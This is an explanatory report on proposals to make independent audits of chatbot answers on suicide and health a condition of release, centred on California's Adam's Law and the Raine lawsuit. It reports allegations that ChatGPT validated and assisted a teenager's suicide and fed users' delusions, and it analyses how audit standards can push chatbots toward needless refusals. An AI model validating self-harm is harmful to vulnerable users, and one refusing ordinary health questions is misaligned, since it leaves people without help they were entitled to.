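# External audits of chatbot accuracy in sensitive domains as a condition of release

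## What an external audit of chatbot answers is, and why it is proposed

In an external audit, an independent party examines an organisation against stated criteria and reports its conclusion. Companies have long had to submit their accounts to such audits. Some legislators and safety advocates now want something similar for chatbots, because people ask them about suicide, illness, abuse and grief. In these sensitive domains, the person asking is often distressed or at risk, and a wrong answer can do serious harm.

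The strictest form of the proposal makes the audit a condition of release. The operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users, could not release a new version until outsiders had checked its answers. Under milder forms, auditors would check a chatbot already in use, or would check the operator's procedures instead of the chatbot's answers.

### Which chatbots, and how many people

General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT take questions on any subject, including medical ones. Companion chatbots play a friend or a character and maintain a relationship across sessions. Health and therapy chatbots are built to handle medical and mental health questions. Legislators have found it hard to draw lines between these products. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that most of the twelve state laws on companion bots cover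 only systems that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which on its face includes general assistants.

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots about health. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare. About 200 million people, a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million or more regular users, ask about healthcare each week, and over 40 million ask every day. OpenAI published those figures in a document that promotes ChatGPT as a health tool, but surveys also show widespread use. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information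 in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, and some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases in use among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

Figures on emotional support are less complete. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by staff of the mental health company Spring Health, cites research finding that one in eight American adolescents and young adults uses chatbots for some form of mental health support. It also cites OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or a plan in conversation with ChatGPT. That is about 0.15% of 800 million users, or one or two in every thousand, so an auditor who drew conversations at random would see very few of the ones that matter most.

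### The death of Adam Raine

Much of the American debate goes back to the April 2025 suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California. On August 26, 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, though the companion chatbot company Character.AI had faced a similar one since the previous autumn.

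Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by lawyers for the family, summarizes the allegations in the complaint. The complaint alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and began over several months to confide in it, and that the chatbot constantly validated even his darkest thoughts and eventually encouraged and assisted his suicide. The parents also allege that OpenAI rushed the model he used, GPT-4o, to market, and they expect to show that the company's own safety team objected. Fortune (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become and let them continue.

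OpenAI denied responsibility in its court answer of November 25, 2025, saying that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selected portions of his chats and that the court needed the rest for context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for breaking its terms of use.

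The court's known orders since then have been procedural and have not decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. In an order of February 3, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge joined the Raine suit with eleven others for coordinated handling, over Matthew Raine's opposition. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that a second judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability.

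Some public statements present as fact what a court has not yet found. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the California bill known as Adam's Law, says Adam lost his life "after coaching by ChatGPT".

The two sides' accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can refer a user to help a hundred times and still write things in the same conversation that no clinician would defend. Counting the referrals doesn't show whether the other messages were safe. Someone has to read them to find out, which is the initial argument for auditing a chatbot's answers.

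### Audits, evaluations, risk assessments and certificates

People in this debate often use these words interchangeably, and the differences matter once a law makes one of them compulsory.

An evaluation is a measurement. VERA-MH, for example, runs simulated conversations about suicide risk with a chatbot, marks each one against criteria that clinicians helped to write, and produces a table of percentages without a pass or fail. An audit must reach a conclusion about whether the chatbot, or its operator, meets criteria fixed in advance. The auditor may well use an evaluation as evidence.

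A risk assessment, usually written by the operator, sets out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, and what the company will do about it. A company can write an excellent one without asking the chatbot any questions. Certification is a formal declaration by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, and a government can require a certificate before a product enters the market. An audit is complete even if its report is damning, whereas a certificate is issued only if the standard is met.

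Who does the testing also matters. An operator's own staff can test earliest and see the most, including internal records and unreleased versions, but the operator decides what they examine and what to tell the public. A contractor brings outside skill, but the public gains little if the operator still sets the scope and controls the report. An independent party can choose its own questions, or take them from the law, and can publish results the operator would not welcome.

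Independent testers usually have limited access to the systems they test. Spring Health's researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI through a programming interface that returns only the model's text, so they did not test the pop-up warnings, timers or handovers to a human that a real user might encounter. In August 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, instead posed as 13-year-olds, as Fortune (2025) reported. Independent tests like these are external audits only if the testers also apply stated criteria and report a conclusion based on them.

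### Checking the controls and checking the answers

In a controls audit, auditors check whether the operator has the required policies, tests and safeguards and follows them. In a response audit, they sample the chatbot's answers and judge whether they are accurate and safe, so an operator can pass either audit and fail the other.

Suppose an operator has a complete crisis protocol. Clinicians advised on it, the company has posted it on its website, software scans every conversation for expressions of suicidal thinking, and a log records each test of that software. A controls auditor confirms that every item is in place and reports full compliance. Now a user spends an hour talking to the chatbot about a breakup and, late in the conversation, mentions in passing something that would make any crisis counsellor stop. The scanning software, built for plainer statements, does not flag it, and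 the chatbot goes on giving cheerful advice about the breakup. This is a miss, a response that fails to recognise or properly handle a danger that was present. Nothing in the operator's files would reveal it, but a response auditor who ran enough conversations of this sort probably would find it. Belli and colleagues chose long simulated conversations largely because users may disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and after many turns, which single-question tests cannot capture.

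Conversely, a chatbot may answer well on the day of the test but get worse after an update the next month because its operator has no procedure for maintaining the quality of its answers. Only an examination of the operator's controls would reveal that this procedure is missing.

Most current law deals with controls. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed require a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming statements and referring the user to help. Only Oregon's and Hawaii's refer, even indirectly, to clinical practice or evidence. The independent audits promised in the California press release are of "operator compliance", which also sounds like a controls audit. Laws focus on controls because they are easy to check. An inspector can establish in an afternoon whether a protocol exists, and two inspectors will agree about it. It is harder to establish whether the answers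 are right, which is what users care about.

### The case for outsiders, and the main doubt about them

Users are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. That is a real benefit, but it is poor evidence of accuracy, since a person who could reliably spot a wrong answer would often have had no need to ask. Users may discover an error only after it has harmed them. A Florida pastor alleges, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. NORC's survey found that trust in AI health information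 was slightly higher among people without regular access to care, who have the fewest chances to check an answer with a doctor.

Americans are warier of using chatbots for emotional support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more respondents thought chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support. Such opinions cannot settle whether chatbots do harm, nor can user satisfaction settle whether they are accurate, so somebody has to examine the answers.

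Operators have a conflict of interest in checking their own chatbots, because they gain from a release at once, while the harm from a bad answer falls first on the user and affects the company later, if at all. Edelson told Fortune that the Raine case would put on trial whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". Eight state attorneys general made related allegations on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their complaints accuse the company of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and list dangerous medical advice among the harms. These claims come from parties trying to win a case, and the eight suits share counsel and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations. But the argument for outside audits doesn't depend on them. A conflict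 of interest was enough to justify outside audits of company accounts, without proof that every company was cheating.

Operators also suffer when their chatbots fail, through lawsuits and lost trust. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress. But those measures came after a death, which is a good argument for checking chatbots before release. It is a weaker argument for having outsiders do the checking. The case for outsiders rests mainly on the operators' conflict of interest.

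The lack of agreement on what counts as a correct answer threatens the whole idea of an external audit. A financial auditor can apply accounting rules, but many chatbot conversations have no settled reference standard, meaning the guideline, fact or expert judgement against which to mark an answer. For example, state laws require referral to a crisis line, and OpenAI cites more than 100 such referrals in its defence. Yet a researcher whom Fortune interviewed about chatbots and suicidal users complained that this response tends to "put it right back on the person". Belli and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus on best practice is still evolving and that the guidance may change "even dramatically". Experts who mark the same answer can also disagree.

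A mistaken standard would do more damage inside a compulsory audit than outside one, because every operator would have to train its chatbot to make the same mistake. If the standard is lopsided and auditors punish only misses, operators are safest with a chatbot that refuses, recites a crisis script or raises an alarm whenever a conversation turns sad. These responses are over-caution errors when the user needed an ordinary answer, and a user who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor may have nowhere else to go.

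This doubt matters more for some questions than for others. Published guidelines cover maximum safe doses and the warning signs of a stroke, and a chatbot that contradicts them is wrong on any reasonable view. It is less clear what a chatbot should write to a widower who cannot sleep. The case for auditing answers is strongest where the danger is acute and the guidance is settled, and weaker elsewhere.

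### The steps of an audit

Two conditions have to hold throughout an audit of answers. The auditor must be independent of the operator, and must be able to see enough of the system to test what users will really meet. The work itself then runs in this order:

1. The auditor finds out what the law requires: which chatbots it covers, at what moment, and whether it asks about controls, responses or both.
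2. For each subject in the audit, the auditor settles on a reference standard.
3. The auditor builds test conversations. People can write or act them, or a simulated user can supply the human side: a language model instructed to play a person with a given history and intention.
4. Clinicians or other experts grade the answers, or an automated grader does, meaning a language model that marks answers against written criteria. In the second case people have to check that its marks agree with theirs.
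5. The auditor turns the grades into a verdict, which means deciding how many misses, and of what severity, are too many, and how far a sample can stand for millions of conversations.
6. After release the auditor checks again, at intervals or whenever the operator makes a substantial modification, an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance.

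## Audit duties in California and other US proposals

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) reports that his office said the law contains the nation's first requirements for independent child safety audits. The law makes an outside audit a condition of release, but only for some companion chatbots and only from 2029, and the audit checks the operator's procedures. Several of these limits were added late, after two years of argument over whether California should require audits at all.

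### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Senator Steve Padilla also wrote SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal and self-harming statements. Early versions also required third-party audits. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, says that legislators "explicitly removed" this requirement after the industry showed them how burdensome it would be and how much proprietary information it might expose. Its letter appears in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. TechNet opposed the audits, so its account of what the industry showed deserves some caution, but SB 243 did pass without them. From July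 2027, operators must instead compile their own annual reports for the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, covering their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services.

A second 2025 bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took the opposite approach and would have regulated what a chatbot might write. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. This standard was very demanding, because a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and its operator can hardly prove that the bad answer was unforeseeable. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes at length, he warned that the bill "may unintentionally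 lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots and promised a new bill built on SB 243.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy organisation that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a California ballot measure with provisions on age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child safety and technology policy groups objected to both the measure and the way it came about in an open letter of March 18, titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, also objected to the ballot route, writing for itself and four other trade associations that such proposals would have limited the Legislature's role. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold,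 and Padilla's SB 1119 and a nearly identical Assembly bill, AB 2023, built on its framework. Audits, which the industry had kept out of SB 243, therefore returned partly through a measure that OpenAI had backed.

The April draft of SB 1119 had a much stronger audit clause than the law that passed. It required the Attorney General to write audit regulations by January 1, 2028, covering who could be an auditor and how auditors should assess compliance. Operators would have needed an audit within 180 days of those regulations and every year after that. The Attorney General would have received every report, shared them with qualified researchers under confidentiality agreements, and published an annual account of compliance rates and deficiencies. By June, the bill also required auditors to be certified by the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*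 (2026).

Most of this disappeared over the summer. The successive digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that the Attorney General's annual report was removed first, followed by the automatic filing of full audit reports. One version added a general duty for operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and the next removed it. Summaries of the older drafts still circulate. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but the summary above it describes an annual risk assessment and an annual public report, neither of which is in the law.

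Companies played a large part in these negotiations. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI worked with the bill's authors, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI eventually supported the bill, a year after it had sided with efforts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. One of Forlini's sources said the negotiations were intense at times but could not disclose which points were the most contentious, so it is unclear whether any company asked for the weaker audit clause.

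### The risk assessment before release

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. As Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026), a law firm's commentary, a chatbot need not be designed for companionship to fit this definition, so the law probably covers some general-purpose assistants. The law excludes customer service bots, certain video game bots, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide only for education or work.

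Nearly all the new duties, including the audit, apply only to operators that allow users under 18. An operator that keeps minors out must check users' ages and publish how it does so. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill on this ground, since it does not allow users under 18. This greatly limits the audit duty in sensitive domains, because it does not cover a 40-year-old who asks a chatbot about chest pain or a husband's death. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, unsuccessfully asked the Legislature to protect users of all ages.

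From July 1, 2027, an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it makes a new or substantially modified chatbot available in California. The assessment has to summarise the results of any evaluation of four kinds of harm to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
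- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must also describe its method, citing the public benchmarks and research it consulted and describing any tests of its own. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This rule is sensible because developers can tune a chatbot to a published test. The operator must name any outside experts who helped develop new tests, though the law does not require it to consult any. It must also take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it has found.

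The risk assessment is the part of Adam's Law that comes closest to requiring a test of the chatbot's answers before release. An operator could hardly evaluate the risk of psychological harm without trying out conversations and reading the replies. But the operator chooses the conversations, grades the answers and sets the passing standard. The law doesn't require it to publish the assessment or file it with anyone. The public instead gets a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm.

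### When the audit really comes first

An operator must have its first child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes a companion chatbot publicly available, whichever is later. The word "later" does most of the work. Take three chatbots, each from an operator that admits minors and has more than $500 million in annual revenue:

| First public release | Risk assessment before release? | First audit due | Does the audit come before release? |
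|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | No, the duty starts in July 2027 | January 1, 2029 | No, it can come 34 months after |
| March 2028 | Yes | January 1, 2029 | No, it can come 10 months after |
| March 2030 | Yes | Before release | Yes |

A chatbot released in 2030 must be audited before release, but one released in 2026 can be in use for almost three years before its first audit. The 2026 chatbot is also exempt from the risk assessment until its operator substantially modifies it after July 2027. That exemption won't last long, because a new model will usually count as a substantial modification, and the big operators release several a year.

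After the first audit, the operator needs another every two years and before releasing any substantial modification "for which the applicable risk assessment shows an increased child safety risk". Suppose the operator of the 2026 chatbot completes its first audit in December 2028 and replaces the underlying model in June 2029. It must assess the new model's risks. If it finds them no greater than before, it can release the model without another audit, and the next one is due in December 2030. If it finds them greater, it needs an audit before release. So for a chatbot already on the market, the operator's own risk assessment determines whether an outside auditor examines a new model before children use it.

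An operator has a motive to find no increase, and the law gives no test for deciding whether there is one. Two things restrain the operator somewhat, but both come after release. The next auditor will examine how the operator made its assessments, and a prosecutor could treat a knowingly false assessment as an intentional violation.

The wording is also unclear about an established company that releases a second, separate chatbot in 2030. On a natural reading, the rule requires an audit before that release. The company could argue that the chatbot is only a new version of its old one, or that an earlier audit already covers it, because the law allows a single audit for a set of "comparable" chatbots and does not define how similar they must be. The law also accepts an audit done under another law if the scope is substantially similar.

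Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from the audit until January 1, 2032. A startup could launch a companion app for teenagers in 2030 and run it for nearly two years without an audit. It would still have to complete a risk assessment and provide all the other protections.

California's law requires an audit before the 2030 chatbot's release, but not a certificate, as the two were distinguished earlier. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, but no provision forbids the operator to release the chatbot after a bad report. Doing so would give the Attorney General evidence of a knowing violation, which is a real deterrent, though weaker than a licensing requirement.

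### What the auditor examines

The law defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs for compliance. That is a controls audit almost by definition, and the required contents of the report bear it out. The auditor has to describe:

- the policies and practices meant to ensure adherence to each requirement of the law;
- the measures against the risks of harm to children, with documentation of the tests of whether those measures work;
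- the controls behind the crisis protocol, the default settings, the limits on what the chatbot may write, and the rules on advertising and data;
- any material deviations from the law;
- the operator's internal controls in general, including whether it has given named senior staff the power to run them.

The chatbot's answers enter the audit through the second item. If the operator tested its suicide safeguards on 5,000 simulated conversations, for example, the auditor must report on that testing. The auditor could also ask to see the failures or run more conversations, but the law neither forbids nor requires this. It guarantees the auditor access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" but does not mention access to the chatbot. This omission matters more before a first release, when only the operator has the chatbot, than afterward, when anyone can open an account.

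The law sets no standard of accuracy. It uses the words "accuracy" and "accurate" only about the operator's own paperwork, such as its website policy and its summary of the audit. It limits the chatbot's answers by requiring "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct towards a child. These include encouraging self-harm, discouraging the child from taking a health worry to a professional or a suitable adult, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively.

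Several of these are clearly worth including, but they are not the same as accuracy. Suppose a 15-year-old asks whether she can take two common medicines together, and the chatbot wrongly says she can. The chatbot has not encouraged self-harm or discouraged her from asking a pharmacist. It is debatable whether it has attempted to "diagnose or treat" her, which is also on the list. The error might well count as a foreseeable physical harm that the risk assessment should have covered. But no provision specifies which guideline the operator or auditor should check the answer against, or how many such errors are too many.

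The ban on attempts to diagnose or treat also encourages over-caution. It exempts only chatbots that federal law regulates as medical devices. CalChamber complained in April that the bill did not distinguish forbidden treatment from "general wellness suggestions", and the enacted wording does not do so either. A cautious operator would therefore have the chatbot decline whenever a child mentions a symptom. Legislators protected age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but added no similar protection for information about illness or bereavement. The audit does not check for over-caution errors.

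### Who reads the report, and what happens to violators

The auditor's report goes to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must write a summary of the findings and send it to the Attorney General, with a responsible officer's statement that the summary is accurate. Within 90 days, it must also write a "high-level summary" of the results and post it on its website. If the audit report arrives on the last permitted day, the public summary would appear around April 2029.

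The Attorney General can ask for the full report only "for cause". The operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information, giving its reasons. The report is confidential after that, though the Attorney General may use it in enforcement. Confidentiality is reasonable because the report may describe exactly how to get around a safeguard. It is less clear why the office that enforces the law should need cause to read it. If the summary is bland and no one complains, the office may have no cause to ask.

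The statute also contains two alternative versions of the audit section, and summaries of the law often describe the wrong one. The first requires the lead auditor to sign the results under penalty of perjury and sets its own rules on the auditor's independence. The second does neither, and applies if a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed it along with SB 813, which covers organisations that verify AI systems. The second version should therefore apply, with AB 1405 supplying the rules on independence. The dates, the exemption and the two summaries are the same in both versions.

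Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The law does not define an affected child, so it is unclear how these penalties would apply to a missing audit. If a court counted every child user, an operator with 100,000 of them could owe $500 million for negligently skipping an audit. A defence lawyer would argue that a missing audit affects no child in particular. Among public prosecutors, only the Attorney General can seek an injunction against an operator.

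A child who has suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages or for a court order of the same kind. Emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. These suits cover violations of the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against harmful conduct, but not the audit. A judge or jury may therefore read a child's conversations line by line after the harm, even though no auditor was required to.

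### The objections, and how the bill changed

CalChamber's letter makes the fullest case against the audits. It argues that they cost too much and that qualified auditors are scarce, citing the experience of companies subject to the European Union's Digital Services Act. It says these companies have spent millions of dollars on outside fees and must begin the next audit as soon as one ends. The letter names no company and gives no breakdown, so the figure is hard to check. TechNet added that audits force companies to show sensitive technical information to outsiders and do not necessarily improve safety more than good internal testing does. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that annual risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately.

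In his published statement on the bill, Padilla spoke of "striking an important balance" between children's safety and innovation but did not address costs. The bill's amendments did, in part by requiring audits every two years instead of every year, a change that Oakland Privacy had also requested. One audit can now cover several similar chatbots, and an audit under another law can count. The amendments also removed researchers' access to audit data and gave operators with less than $500 million in revenue an exemption until 2032. That exemption leaves little of the objection on cost, since a $2 million audit would take 0.4% of one year's revenue, every other year, for the smallest operator that the law covers before 2032.

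The exemption would probably cover most makers of companion chatbots. The Senate's May fiscal analysis, also titled *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, cites an estimate of over 100 companion chatbot apps in active use worldwide, and few of their makers are likely to take in half a billion dollars a year. The startups' complaint about cost is fair, but a lonely 14-year-old is no safer with a small company's chatbot than with a large one's, and a small company is less likely to employ anyone who knows about suicide prevention.

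The complaint about overlap with SB 243 had more substance. TechNet pointed out that operators would have to remind minors to take a break every three hours under one law and give them "periodic" notices under the other, and would face two different legal definitions of sexual content. The Legislature dealt with this by repealing SB 243's provisions on known minors. Two crisis protocol requirements remain, one for all users and a more detailed one for children, but an operator can presumably meet both with a single document. TechNet and CalChamber also wanted the state to learn from SB 243 before legislating again. CalChamber overstated that argument by writing that SB 243 takes effect only in July 2027. The annual reports start then, but the crisis protocol has been mandatory since January 2026.

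CalChamber's best argument is that audits must proceed "against clear standards", and that the effects of a chatbot on minors are too complex for that. Researchers who have spent their careers on the effects of technology have not reached firm conclusions, so an auditing firm can hardly be expected to. This argument has merit, but it applies much better to whether months of companionship harm a teenager than to whether a chatbot recognises a plain statement of suicidal intent, where an auditor could reach a definite finding. Legislators never separated the two questions. The early drafts left the Attorney General to write the auditors' procedures, and CalChamber asked the Legislature to define the role of audits itself. The enacted law lists what the report must contain, but leaves auditors to find their own criteria for judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

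### Other states and Congress

Other states have passed many chatbot laws since 2025, but few require tests of the chatbots' answers. The twelve companion bot laws discussed earlier centre on crisis protocols. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI, according to Eichen and Leong. Washington's HB 2225 (2026) requires disclosures, protections for minors and a published protocol on self-harm, but no outside audit. New York legislators passed a bill that builds on the language of the vetoed AB 1064, and two of the groups that wanted a stronger SB 1119 cited the New York bill as a model for California. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Cooley (2026), but these audits cover the developers of the most advanced models and their compliance programmes.

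Utah has gone furthest in addressing accuracy, although its law requires almost nothing on the subject. HB 452 (2025) gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence against certain legal claims if they have written, filed and followed a suitable policy. The policy must provide for testing before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. It must also provide for regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy, which may include internal or external audits.

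Utah's law names accuracy, requires testing before release from suppliers who want the defence, and gives a comparison that an ordinary person can understand. The comparison is hard to make because nobody has a ready figure for the risk of an hour with a licensed therapist. Suppliers may also do all the testing themselves, or forgo the defence and do none. The law covers only chatbots that present themselves as a source of therapy or that a reasonable person would take for one, which leaves out most of the conversations about suicide that people have with general assistants. California, by contrast, requires an outside auditor but sets no standard for the chatbot's answers.

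The main chatbot bills of 2025 in Congress focus on access. As introduced, the GUARD Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, and Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would require parental consent and the monitoring of conversations for suicidal statements. Neither text provides for outsiders to test the chatbots' answers. A ban on minors' use would make part of California's audit pointless, but not the part on whether age checks work.

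The US proposal that goes furthest on outside testing is a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's maker, about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked for safety tests before release, with the results published before each rollout, and for third-party audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also asked the companies to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings without the company's approval. Adam's Law has no equivalent of that last request, and its auditor works under the operator's confidentiality terms, which may prohibit taking notes.

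## How other regulatory frameworks treat testing before and after release

Unlike California under Adam's Law, medical device regulators can keep a product off the market until they have evidence that it is safe and does what its maker claims. But they oversee only products with a medical purpose, and most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain or suicide are using one without such a purpose. European and Chinese laws cover more of the chatbots people use, but they seldom address whether answers about illness or suicide are correct.

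### Medical devices and intended use

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention mainly from the product's labels, advertising and design. Suppose two apps run on the same language model and give a tearful, sleepless user identical advice. One maker advertises its app as a treatment for depression, and the other advertises its app as a companion for stressful days. The FDA may require a clinical trial of the first app and never review the second.

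FDA guidance from January 2026 confirmed a wide exemption for low-risk "general wellness" products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the agency's examples. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, described the exemption more broadly in an interview reported in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, as long as they don't claim it is medical grade.

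The exemption has limits. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a commentary from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, points out that a product's functions, as well as its marketing, can bring it under FDA oversight. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues on similar grounds that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. The FDA has not acted on that view, and in September 2026 MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside the agency's purview.

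### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The members considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that mimics a therapist, intended for an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy.

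According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted clinical evidence before release, with outcome measures suited to the condition, participants who resemble real patients, and statistics that account for adverse events and false negatives. It doubted that a waiting list made a good comparison group. After release, the committee said, the manufacturer should keep collecting the same kinds of evidence and make sure the chatbot does not drift from its intended use.

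The committee asked for more as the FDA made the scenario riskier. For a version that diagnoses and treats people without a doctor, members wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, and a device developed separately for each age group.

Members of the public disagreed about the wellness exemption. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said that existing FDA rules already deal with the main risks of such products. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the exemption rests on a flawed distinction, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her argument is stronger where suicide is concerned, because a maker can't control what users confide to a chatbot,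 whatever purpose it chooses for the product.

Two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to make companies provide interfaces through which independent researchers could test the models and simulate crises. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that a company might cite an FDA authorisation in its defence when an injured user sued. A company could use a favourable audit report the same way.

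### The few products that have got through

In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, which bills it as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the model only handles the conversation with patients, by voice or text, while a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses under a plan set by their own doctor. That may be why a government spokesperson could tell MedTech Dive nine months later that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device.

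An FDA pilot scheme has allowed a therapy agent to reach American patients without authorisation. Under the *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*, manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while they offer a device through one particular Medicare programme. In exchange, they collect data on how the device performs in real use. One participant is Limbic, whose service Unpacked provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with depression. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over.

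*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides device companies through FDA review, describes the published evidence on Limbic's system. Researchers randomly assigned 227 people to one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of therapeutic competence without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's full system averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the language models alone, and also outscored the human therapists. But the study covered single sessions with volunteers and did not measure whether patients got better.

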